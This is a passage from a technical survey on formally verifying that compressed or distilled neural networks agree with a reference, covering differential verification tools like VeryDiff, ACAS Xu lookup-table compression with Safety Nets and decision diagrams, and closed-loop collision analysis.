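So the new difference comes from the old difference, scaled by the reference network's weights, and from the changes in the weights and constants. The formula multiplies y only by the change in the weights. If that change and the old difference are both small, the bounds are much narrower than those from subtracting two separate ranges, although they still widen as the range of y grows. For example, take weights 2 and 2.1, with x and y both in [0.9, 1.1] and the old difference Δ in [-0.01, 0.01]. The formula gives a new difference between -0.13 and -0.07, while subtracting the separate ranges of 2x and 2.1y gives [-0.51, 0.31].

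The ReLU step is harder because each of the two units may be on for the whole region, off for the whole region, or unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. That makes nine combinations:

- If both units are off, the difference becomes 0. If both are on, it stays Δ.
- If exactly one is off, only the other unit's output counts, with a minus sign if that unit belongs to the fast policy. This covers four combinations.
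- If one is on and the other is unstable, the difference is Δ plus a correction. When the fast policy's unit is the unstable one, the correction is min(0, y), which lies between y's lowest value and 0.
- If both are unstable, the new difference lies somewhere between 0 and Δ, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart.

In the unstable cases, *ReluDiff* bounded the difference between two fixed numbers. These bounds are sound, but they discard how the difference depends on the input, so later layers can no longer use that dependence to cancel terms. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, used sloping linear bounds instead, which keep part of the dependence. It also gave some hidden units their own symbols, so that a unit's uncertainty could cancel when the unit appeared twice in a later formula.

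VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues, does this with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called generators, each of which can be anything from -1 to 1. In the running example, x = 3e, where e is the only generator at the start. An affine step changes the centre and the multiples and loses nothing. An unstable ReLU has a bend, which no such formula can follow, so the tool encloses it in a sloping band and adds a new generator for the position within the band. If the input runs from l to u, the band has slope u/(u - l). For ReLU(x - 1), with l = -4 and u = 2, the slope is 1/3 and the band is

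e + 1/3 + (2/3)e', where e' is the new generator.

VeryDiff runs three such calculations side by side, one for each network and one for the difference. The first layers of g and h are identical, so the difference is 0 after the first affine step and after the ReLUs. In the output layer, only the weight on the second unit differs, by 0.1, so the difference is 0.1 times the band above and ranges from -0.13 to 0.2. The lower end is slightly worse than the 0 that intervals give, because the band goes below zero and the ReLU does not. In return, zonotopes record how each value depends on the input, which matters more in deeper networks.

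### Soundness and splitting

The proof that VeryDiff is sound follows one input through the layers. Both networks receive the same input, so their difference starts at 0, and the tool starts with the same value. Suppose that, before a given layer, the three calculations contain the true values of both networks and their true difference for one common setting of the generators. This remains true after an affine step because the affine formula is exact. Each of the nine ReLU cases either computes the new difference from the other calculations or widens the bounds enough to include it. The calculations therefore also contain the true values and difference at the output. If the bounds on every output difference lie strictly between -ε and ε, no input in the region can violate ε-equivalence in L∞.

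If the bounds are too wide, VeryDiff cuts the region in half along one input and tries to prove agreement on each half. Because the halves cover the region, proving both proves the whole. A cut can shrink the bounds directly, or indirectly by making an unstable unit stable. VeryDiff estimates both effects for every input and cuts along the one with the largest total. *ReluDiff* chose the input using the difference between the two networks' gradients. Because VeryDiff cuts only along the input axes, Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

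Fukuda and colleagues study one network on two nearby inputs, which gives two copies of each unit. They split on the sign of Δ, the difference between the two copies before the ReLU. In each case, the difference after the ReLU lies in a triangle between 0 and Δ, which two straight lines enclose without slack. They report that this did better on 817 problems than splitting on whether a single unit is on or off. The same split is possible in principle for two networks, since the ReLU difference obeys the same rule there.

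### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence on two older sets of problems. The first has 306 queries comparing each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with a copy missing 5 to 30% of its units, with ε = 0.05. The second has 701 queries comparing one network for handwritten digits with a copy that had 5% of its units pruned, with ε = 1. In the second set, the regions surround 100 reference images and allow either slight changes to every pixel or any value for a few chosen pixels.

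All tools ran on a single thread of an ordinary desktop processor, with a two-minute limit per query. The speed-up in the table is the median over the queries that both tools solved.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved equivalent | VeryDiff's speed-up | Digits: proved equivalent | VeryDiff's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | | 352 | |
| VeryDiff without difference tracking | 149 | 0.8 | 23 | 0.9 |
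| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 15.4 | 175 | 516.9 |
| Marabou | 110 | 141.3 | 10 | 183.9 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 37.3 | 0 | 12.6 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 7,224.8 | 7 (of 400 tried) | |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers, which received the pairs as product networks. MILPEquiv uses a mixed-integer encoding. NNEquiv is the 2021 tool of Teuber and colleagues, which follows sets of inputs through both networks and subtracts the results at the end. NeuroDiff is missing because its code checks only one output, usually the predicted class. In a separate comparison on that property, VeryDiff's median speed-up over it was 43 on ACAS Xu and 4.5 on digits.

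The second row is the most informative. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved almost as much with difference tracking switched off, and typically ran a little faster. Its lead over α,β-CROWN there must come from something else, perhaps input splitting, which suits networks with only five inputs. On the digit network, which has 784 inputs, difference tracking raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352, and without it VeryDiff proved nothing on the largest regions. Halving 784 inputs one at a time makes slow progress, so the bounds computed before any splitting have to be nearly tight enough for a proof.

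The speed-ups are less reliable than the numbers of proofs. α,β-CROWN can use a graphics processor, and took first place in the 2026 competition with one, but here it ran on a single processor thread. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the speed-up of 517 may be exaggerated, because their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time on the digit problems on refining bounds. It still found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on those problems, 110 against 62. They suspect this is because it starts with a quick search for bad inputs.

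### When only the top choice matters

Difference tracking did not help with top-1 equivalence. On the pruned digit networks, VeryDiff proved 885 queries with it and 895 without it.

The reason is a matter of margins. Suppose the reference network ranks class k first, and let m_r = r_k - r_j be its lead over another class j. The same lead in the fast policy is

m_f = m_r - (Δ_k - Δ_j), where Δ_k = r_k - f_k and Δ_j = r_j - f_j.

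Suppose a checker has shown that Δ_k - Δ_j is between -0.1 and 0.1. Top-1 equivalence assumes only that the reference network's margin of k over j, m_r, is at least 0, so the checker can conclude only that the fast policy's margin, m_f, is at least -0.1. The fast policy could therefore still score j above k, and the same problem remains if the bound shrinks to 0.001. Teuber and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of differential verification, regardless of the shapes used for the bounds. Their argument applies to regions where the reference network comes close to a tie. Where the reference network always has a clear winner, a bound on the difference could prove that the fast policy has the same winner, but a bound on the fast policy alone will often prove this too.

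The confidence-based relation, δ-top-1 equivalence, supplies the missing margin. If the reference network's confidence is at least 0.9, its top class k leads every other class j by at least 2.2, so a bound on Δ_k - Δ_j below 2.2 is enough to prove that both networks choose k. For every pair of classes, VeryDiff solves a linear optimisation problem that maximises f_j - f_k over all values within the bounds for which the reference network prefers k by the required lead. If none of these maximums is above zero, the relation holds.

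The condition on the lead is exact for two classes but too loose for more than two. With five classes and δ = 0.9, it accepts some scores with a confidence of only 0.69. A proof then covers more inputs than it needs to, which is harmless, but the solver may report a violation on an input that the relation exempts.

The main test used small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where data must be selected in real time. Teuber and colleagues pruned four networks by 10 to 50% and retrained them briefly, which gave 40 pairs and 1,600 queries. They found real counterexamples for 1,427 queries, which is not surprising because some of the pruned networks had dropped from about 75% accuracy to below 50%. Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 325.

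VeryDiff proved 73 equivalences without difference tracking, so tracking added few proofs overall, but the ones it added are more useful. The seven proofs that needed tracking had δ between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three that succeeded only without it had δ = 1 - 10^-7, which exempts almost every input. For one pair of networks with 40 hidden units each, VeryDiff proved 0.9-top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds. Without tracking, it had covered 19% of the region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many cuts.

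### Weights that do not line up

Difference tracking works best when the two networks have similar weights in the same places. In tests on networks that classify rice grains, it made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster in the median when the weights had changed little. The speedup was smaller when the weights had changed more, and smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

If one layer is narrower, the checker can pad it with units that always output zero. If one network is shallower, the checker can add a layer after a ReLU that passes the values through unchanged. But padding doesn't make the weights similar. Swapping the two hidden units of g, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, but the interval version of the method now compares ReLU(x + 1) with ReLU(x - 1) in both places and bounds the difference by [-8, 8]. Tracking the difference therefore gives a looser bound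 than separate intervals, which give [-6, 6].

A checker can undo a simple swap of hidden units by matching the units first. A student network trained from scratch on the reference procedure's answers is harder to check because its hidden units may not correspond to the reference network's. Differential verification is therefore a tool for pruned and lightly retrained networks, and the product network is still the general method for a student with its own architecture.

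Quantised networks store numbers with few bits. If only the weights are rounded, the original and quantised networks are an ordinary pair of similar networks. For example, rounding the weights of h to the nearest quarter turns 0.9 into 1 and h into g, which changes the output by up to 0.2. If the network also rounds the values between layers, each rounding with step size s can add up to s/2 to the difference, and a solver needs an integer variable for each rounded value. Teuber and colleagues point to QEBVerif, a tool for quantised networks that is sound and complete but doesn't apply directly to other kinds. They left quantised networks out of their own tests because no available equivalence tool has a principled argument that its results still hold under floating-point rounding.

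Hardware designers can avoid the problem by comparing bits. *EquivFusion* (2026) translates a specification written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and a circuit of logic gates into a common form and passes both to a solver. The solver proved the circuit equivalent to the specification when the inputs and outputs were 8 bits wide, but found that the two differed when the outputs were extended to 32 bits.

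### How large the networks can be

The digit network in the table has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 89,000 weights, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Teuber and colleagues also tested VeryDiff on a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, but they pool their counts across sizes, so the counts don't show whether any of the proofs were for that network. For compressed networks, *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates instead.

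These sizes are far below the 138 million parameters of VGG-16, an image classifier in the 2026 competition, but the queries about VGG-16 involve only one network and small changes to single images, in some cases to a single pixel. A small region usually leaves few units unstable.

An intermediate problem is showing that one network treats every pair of nearby inputs in a large region alike. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) extended VeryDiff's method to this problem in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They say that the best earlier tool handled up to 15 ReLUs, while theirs handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide or with six layers of 50.

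Checks on language models are possible when the two implementations share the same weights and differ only in how the software carries out the calculation. Emerge, the tool in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compares models in the Transformers library with faster versions in the serving system vLLM. It first matches inputs and weights, including matrices that one implementation stores transposed. If two identical operations have matching inputs, their outputs must match too, so large parts of the model need no numerical bounds. Where the operations differ but produce the same values in a trial run, Emerge proposes a rule that equates them. For example, in GPT-2, one implementation splits a matrix into pieces of width 512 and the other splits it into three equal parts. These are equivalent only if the matrix has a width of 1,536.

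An SMT solver proved that rule. Emerge only tests the rule on random inputs for operations whose inner workings it cannot analyse, such as vLLM's combined attention step. Emerge caught 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 that developers had not known about, but it is not a sound checker, because a false rule can pass the random tests.

### Certificates that a proof assistant can check

Verifiers sometimes have bugs. Teuber and colleagues found 13 queries on which Marabou reported a false counterexample although all the other tools had proved equivalence. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for α,β-CROWN. False counterexamples are easy to expose by running the networks on them. A false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or somebody built the problem with a known answer.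 The competition's organisers would eventually like to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

For a distilled network, such a proof could be written in Lean. In the running example, the theorem is that |g(x) - h(x)| ≤ 1/5 for every real x with -3 ≤ x ≤ 3. An untrusted program can find a list of boxes that cover the domain, with bounds on the difference for each. Lean's kernel then has to confirm that the boxes leave no gap, that the bounds follow from the weights, and that none exceeds 1/5. For g and h, a single box is enough.

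Even plain intervals take a lot of computation, because they need two multiplications per weight and box, one for each end of the interval. For a pair of ACAS Xu networks and a thousand boxes, that makes about 52 million multiplications, and they have to be exact, so the fractions grow longer from layer to layer. Proving once that a checking program is correct and then running it can save much of this work, but one also has to trust whatever compiles and runs the program.

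Another option is to prove the method correct instead of each result. Athavale and colleagues did this for the core of their argument in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Their proof rules out a mistake in the mathematics, but an error in the code that implements the method could still produce a false certificate.

A theorem also applies only to the exact weights written in it. In double precision, a computer stores the weight 0.9 in h as the nearest available fraction, which is about 2 × 10^-17 larger, so a proof that uses 9/10 is about a slightly different network. Every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, so the theorem can use the stored weights instead. The tolerance still needs a separate allowance for rounding while the network runs.

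## Checking every entry of a finite reference table

If the reference procedure is a finite table, the checker can run the fast policy on every entry and compare the answers, without solvers or bounds. The best-documented case is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which airliners carry today. ACAS Xa gives advisories to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, adds the turn advisories described earlier.

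### Where the table comes from

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a penalty for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A state in the horizontal part of ACAS Xu has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The model penalizes collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so that the system avoids collisions without constantly disturbing the flight.

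Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the encounter and gives each action a in each state s a score:

Q(s, a) = -c(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q(s', a')

Here c is the immediate cost, P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and the maximum is the score of the best action in s'. Suppose a collision scores -100, and c is 1 for turning and 0 for continuing. In some state with one second left, the aircraft collides with probability 0.5 if it continues and 0.1 if it turns. Continuing scores -50 and turning scores -1 - 10 = -11. In an earlier state, continuing leads to this dangerous state with probability 0.05 and otherwise to safety, which scores 0, while turning always leads to safety. Continuing scores 0.05 × -11 = -0.55 and turning scores -1, so the best advisory is not to turn yet.

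The real computation does this for every point on a grid. Even the reduced grid has 120 million points with five scores each, which accounts for the 2 GB or more mentioned earlier. Modern computers can easily hold this much, but a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

### Training networks on the table

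Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, which disagreed with the table's advisory on more than 6% of entries when limited to 100 MB. Their neural network disagreed on 2.02%, which is still about 2.4 million entries.

The best two scores in a state are often close, so a small error can swap them. An error can change the choice only if the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates another's, so the network's loss function penalises these errors more than errors in the opposite direction. When trained with ordinary squared error, which penalises both directions equally, the network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, compared with the 90–94% mentioned earlier.

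The network was small but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The system may have to handle 30 intruders, which requires hundreds of evaluations per second. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table by previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each. These ran slightly faster than the table but at first performed worse, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters against 1.47 for the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that switches on abruptly when the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks are poor at representing jumps, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the outputs with a formula. After this and one other change to the training, the rate was 1.45.

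A high average can hide errors in the entries that matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the early networks with the table. The networks matched it on 92–99% of the entries where the advisory is to keep going, but on only 57–70% of those where it is to turn. Some of this gap may come from a version difference, because the tables in this comparison have ten values for the time variable and the networks were designed for nine.

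### The Safety Net

A Safety Net corrects a network's errors by storing them. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for ACAS Xu, and Christensen and colleagues use a simpler version. Let G be the grid, T(x) the table's advisory at grid point x, and f(x) the network's advisory at x.

1. Run the network on every x in G.
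2. Wherever f(x) differs from T(x), store x and T(x) in an exception table.
3. At run time, look x up in the exception table first. If it is there, return the stored advisory. Otherwise run the network.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. If f(x) differs from T(x), the exception table contains x and the system returns T(x). If f(x) equals T(x), the system runs the network, which returns T(x). The proof holds regardless of the quality of f, though a better network makes the system smaller because it needs fewer exceptions. With a network that never advised a turn, the system would still match the table, but the exception table would have to contain every entry with a turn.

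In the running example, a table can list the reference procedure's outputs at the whole numbers from -3 to 3. The altered network h matches the table at five of these seven points, but returns -1.1 at x = 2 and -1.2 at x = 3, where the table has -1. Storing the two correct values in an exception table gives exact agreement at all seven points. However, h returns -1.15 at x = 2.5, and the exception table has no entry for that input.

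The proof also assumes that the network computes the same outputs in the aircraft as it did during the check. Rounding can change the order of nearly tied scores, so developers have to run the check on the final software and hardware or make sure that the aircraft's arithmetic matches the check's bit for bit.

### The German Aerospace Center's study

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which gives turn advisories, and VCAS, which gives climb or descend advisories. HCAS has one network for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. VCAS has one for each of nine previous advisories. The number of exceptions in the table below is calculated from the other figures.

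| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, all subsystems | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

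The researchers trained and tested each network on the complete table. The aim was to memorise it, since the grid contains no new inputs. Normally this would be a mistake, because a network that memorises its training data can fail on new inputs. They also trained the networks to output only the best advisory instead of all the scores, which reduced the typical number of exceptions by at least a factor of ten in the smaller networks. Increasing the network size beyond three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units didn't help much.

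The exception tables make up 99.4% of the VCAS total, mainly because each exception takes about 280 bytes in the search structure Christensen and colleagues used, although its coordinates and advisory need only 17 bytes. They estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB, so there is more to gain from changing the file format than from improving the network.

These sizes don't apply to the real ACAS X. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). HCAS also covers distances only up to 56,000 feet instead of about 85,000, and VCAS covers climb rates up to 6,000 feet per minute instead of 10,000. Both systems simplify the record of the previous advisory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per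 horizontal subsystem, more than 20,000 times as many as in HCAS. They present the study as a demonstration of the method.

### What the regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine-learning systems in a 2024 concept paper. Objective LM-04 requires a numerical bound on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data (a generalisation bound). EASA acknowledges in its guidance that statistical bounds are often too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net achieves a bound of zero because the developers have checked every input on the grid and corrected every error.

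Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 require developers to verify the trained network, and later the software that contains it, against the system's requirements. For a Safety Net the requirement is the table, and the check covers every entry. Other objectives concern stability and robustness, including under unusual combinations of inputs, which the check also covers if they are on the grid. A simple range test can detect inputs outside the grid's limits, but another part of the aircraft's system must then handle them.

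This is the researchers' interpretation of the objectives, not a ruling by EASA. EASA's June 2026 draft splits LM-04 into a bound derived in advance and a check afterwards, and the Safety Net helps only with the check. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) had already presented an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, for the ACAS Xu version.

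### Between the grid points

Real encounters almost never fall exactly on a grid point. In the HCAS grid, neighbouring distances are up to 8,000 feet apart and neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart.

Christensen and colleagues' system rounds the input to the nearest grid point before it consults the exception table or the network. If the original system rounds the same way, checking every grid point proves that the two agree on every input within the grid's limits, because both round each input to the same point. However, Christensen and colleagues claim agreement only on the grid, because they describe the original as interpolating, or blending, the scores of neighbouring entries. Julian and colleagues, whom they cite for this, instead report "nearest-neighbor interpolation", which is rounding. Boniol and colleagues also describe the original as using the nearest entry.

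It matters which description is correct because blending can produce an advisory that neither neighbour has. Suppose the scores for keeping going, weak left and strong left are (0, -2, -10) at one grid point and (-10, -2, 0) at the next. The best advisory is to keep going at the first point and strong left at the second. Halfway between them, the blended scores are (-5, -2, -5), so the best advisory is weak left, which a system that rounds would never give here.

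Damour and colleagues checked the space between the grid points directly by dividing it into boxes with neighbouring grid points as corners. They used verification tools to determine which advisories the network could give inside each box, and a box passed if the table had each of these advisories at one of the box's corners. They used abstract interpretation first, then SMT solvers for the boxes it left undecided. They put boxes without a proof in the exception table. This establishes refinement as defined earlier, with the corner advisories as the permitted answers.

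The box certificate covers continuous inputs without rounding, but it is a looser requirement than agreement on the grid. If the table says "keep going" at one entry and "weak left" at all the surrounding entries, every box around that entry permits both advisories. A network that outputs "weak left" throughout therefore passes, even though it is wrong at that entry. The proofs also required much more computation than running the network once per entry, and Damour and colleagues limited them to aircraft at the same altitude with one fixed speed each, which left 304,000 boxes.

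Matching the table's best advisory is also not enough to reproduce everything that ACAS Xu does with the table. Because sensors are inexact, the system represents the encounter as several possible states with weights, and picks the advisory with the highest weighted average score. Suppose there are three equally likely states. In two of them, staying on course scores 1 point more than turning, and in the third, turning scores 50 points more. Turning has the higher average, even though staying on course is the best advisory in two of the three states. A system that stores only the best advisory for each state has no record of the 50-point difference, so it can't compute this average. The same problem arises with several intruders, where ACAS Xu combines the scores for each. Christensen and colleagues are right that dropping the scores changes nothing at a single grid point, but the full system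 needs the scores to combine states and intruders.

### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the table with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. Here is a table with eight entries:

| | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow intruder | turn | turn | keep going | keep going |
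| Fast intruder | turn | turn | turn | keep going |

The diagram needs only three tests. If the distance is below 2, the action is to turn. Otherwise, if the intruder is slow, the action is to keep going. If the intruder is fast, the action is to turn when the distance is even and keep going when it is odd. Testing the intruder's speed first would take four tests, because the diagram would have to check whether the distance is below 2 separately for slow and fast intruders.

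Two rules keep the diagram small. If both outcomes of a test lead to the same place, the software removes the test. If two parts of the diagram are identical, the software keeps one copy and directs both paths to it. For a fixed order of tests, every function then has exactly one diagram. To check whether two tables are equivalent, the software therefore only has to build both diagrams with the same test order and compare them.

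The ACAS Xu tables are well suited to this because neighbouring entries usually have the same advisory. Each of the five tables, one per previous advisory, has nearly 90 million entries, and 30 bits are enough to number the values of the six remaining variables. Boniol and colleagues number them in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring regions are therefore more likely to share parts of the diagram. For one table, the software then searched for a better order of tests, which reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

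They translated the diagrams into a C program of about 1.5 million lines, which returned the right advisory for every entry of the tables. The comparison below is for one previous advisory, with times measured on a desktop computer.

| | Size | Average time | Longest time | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs | It is the reference |
| Early networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs | Partial |
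| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 2,640 µs | Every entry |

Part of the reduction comes from leaving out the scores. At three bits each, the advisories alone would take up about 34 MB, so the diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than a plain list of the same information. The timings also call for some caution, because the shortest time reported for a network, 9 nanoseconds, is too short for a processor to multiply its roughly 13,000 weights. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. All these times are far below the one second between advisories, so speed is not a reason to prefer either.

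Nobody seems to have built a modern Safety Net and a decision diagram for the same table. Boniol and colleagues put the size of a network with a Safety Net at 65 MB or more, but for an earlier system with one variable held fixed. A rough calculation is more favourable to the Safety Net. Storing an exception's table position and advisory takes at least 30 bits, or about 4 bytes. Networks of 0.5 MB plus their Safety Net would therefore match the largest diagram's 2.8 MB if the networks were right on about 99.4% of the entries. The HCAS networks are more accurate than that, but on a far smaller grid.

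The two methods give the same guarantee on the grid, and both depend on rounding for inputs between grid points. The decision diagram is easier to certify because it involves no training and tests bits, which avoids the arithmetic rounding errors that could change a network's answer. But it has no scores, so it can't handle several intruders, and Boniol and colleagues expect adding scores would make it much larger. A network can represent scores compactly, which is a good reason to use one, but Christensen and colleagues' networks no longer output them. For a system that needs only the best advisory, the decision diagram currently looks like the better choice.

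Diagrams also make it easy to check the reference itself. The software combines a table's diagram with one that describes violations of a property, and a non-empty result contains a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the networks and proved for some of those networks. They found that four fail on at least one of the five tables, and confirmed the violations by looking up the counterexamples in the original tables.

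### Flights that end in a collision

Whether aircraft that follow the advisories stay apart depends on the closed loop, in which each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran analysed this loop for the 45 early networks. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

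The search runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cases.
2. For each case, compute the exact set of states one second earlier that lead there under a given advisory. This is possible because the motion is linear while the turn rate stays the same.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the ones for which a network gives that advisory.
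4. Continue backwards from these states until none are left or one is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system isn't active yet.

If no collision leads back to such a starting point, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay the flight without rounding. If the replay also ends in a collision, it is a counterexample for the original networks. If not, they make the cells smaller and search again.

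The first search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. The table describes four of the flights found, with speeds in feet per second.

| What happens | Own speed | Intruder's speed |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide | 140 | 1,113 |
| The aircraft has cleared the intruder's path, and the system turns it back | 114 | 1,100 |
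| The system keeps advising a right turn in the last seconds, when stopping the turn might have avoided the collision | 964 | 1,198 |
| The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision | 111 | 390 |

Random simulation is much worse at finding such flights. Under the same ideal conditions, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average if the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. If their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. For own-aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the backward search also proved in 32 minutes that the networks with rounded inputs never allow a collision.

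Bak and Tran tested the networks, not the table, so their results don't establish that the table is unsafe. To find the cause of a collision, one would have to replay the flight and look up the table's advisory for each second. If the network's advisories all match the table's, the table has the same flaw and a Safety Net would preserve it. If any differ, the network's error changed the flight, although the table might still have led to a collision by another route.

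The last flight in the table looks like a network error. The advisory switches when the intruder's bearing passes from -180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the error, and Christensen and colleagues think it also explains many of the HCAS networks' errors. But in the first flight, a reference table with the same range couldn't have started the turn any earlier, though it might have advised a sharper one. The reference table isn't perfect either, given the near-collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations, which included sensor noise.

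The simplified systems also leave out much of what happens in these flights. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, but the intruder is faster in all four collisions and at least three times as fast in three of them. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185, their method proved the early networks with rounded inputs safe in about a minute. A Safety Net for HCAS therefore hasn't been tried in the conditions in which the early networks failed.

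The backward search only needs to run a policy on rounded states, so it would work equally well on the table, a decision diagram or a Safety Net that rounds its inputs. Running it on the table would show whether the reference procedure is itself safe under these ideal conditions.

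## From agreement at each step to safety over a whole run

In a closed loop, each action changes the next input, so a limit on the error at each step doesn't by itself limit what happens over a whole run. It also doesn't guarantee that every action is permitted. The altered network h from the running example stays within 0.2 of its reference procedure everywhere, but at x = 3 it returns a push of -1.2, which is below the permitted minimum of -1.

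Clipping the output of h to [-1, 1] repairs this fault. It turns every value between -1.2 and -1 into -1, which is what the reference procedure returns there, so the clipped network equals the reference procedure on the whole domain. Clipping does not guarantee exact equality in general. But if the reference procedure's outputs always lie within the limits, clipping moves any output outside them closer to the reference procedure's and leaves the rest unchanged. Clipping also takes only two ReLUs, since 1 - ReLU(2 - ReLU(v + 1)) is v clipped to [-1, 1], so a checker for ReLU networks can analyse the clipped network too.

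### How errors grow

Even with clipping, the states under h and under the reference procedure can drift apart. Starting from x = 3, they differ by up to 0.28 before both policies bring the state to 0 at the third step.

An unstable system may not allow such a recovery. Suppose the next state is x' = 2x + u, with u still in [-1, 1]. At x = 1, a push of -1 just holds the state in place. A policy that pushes with -0.99, an error of only 0.01, lets the state move to 1.01. From there, even the full push at every step leads to 1.02, then 1.04, then 1.08. The distance from 1 doubles each time, and no later decision can bring the state back to 1.

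Bounding the drift in general requires Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output changes per unit of change in its input. Let L_x be the constant for the current state's effect on the next state, and L_u the constant for the push's effect. A push that is wrong by up to ε shifts the next state by up to L_u ε from where the correct push would have put it. Alsmeier and colleagues treat this shift as an external disturbance, like a gust of wind.

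Let d_n be the largest possible distance, after n steps, between the state that a plan predicts and the state that results from carrying out the plan with these errors. One more step stretches the existing distance by a factor of at most L_x and adds a new shift:

d_(n+1) ≤ L_x d_n + L_u ε

Starting from d_0 = 0 and adding up the shifts gives

d_n ≤ L_u ε (L_x^n - 1)/(L_x - 1).

If L_x = 1, the fraction becomes n. With L_x = 1.1, L_u = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, each step adds a shift of 0.01, and the bound after ten steps is about 0.16. The table shows how much the bound changes with L_x when L_u and ε stay the same.

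| L_x | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 11.64 |

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst error at every step and no correction in between. A controller that remeasures the state and replans will usually do better.

### Leaving room for the error

The main way to get a safety guarantee for an imitated MPC controller is to change the reference procedure before copying it:

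1. Choose a tolerance ε and treat every error up to ε as a disturbance.
2. Design the MPC controller so that it keeps the system safe and stable under any disturbance of that size.
3. Prove that the network's output is always within ε of the controller's.

The proof in step 2 covers every disturbance within the bound, whatever its cause. It therefore covers the network's errors too, even if they always point in the worst direction.

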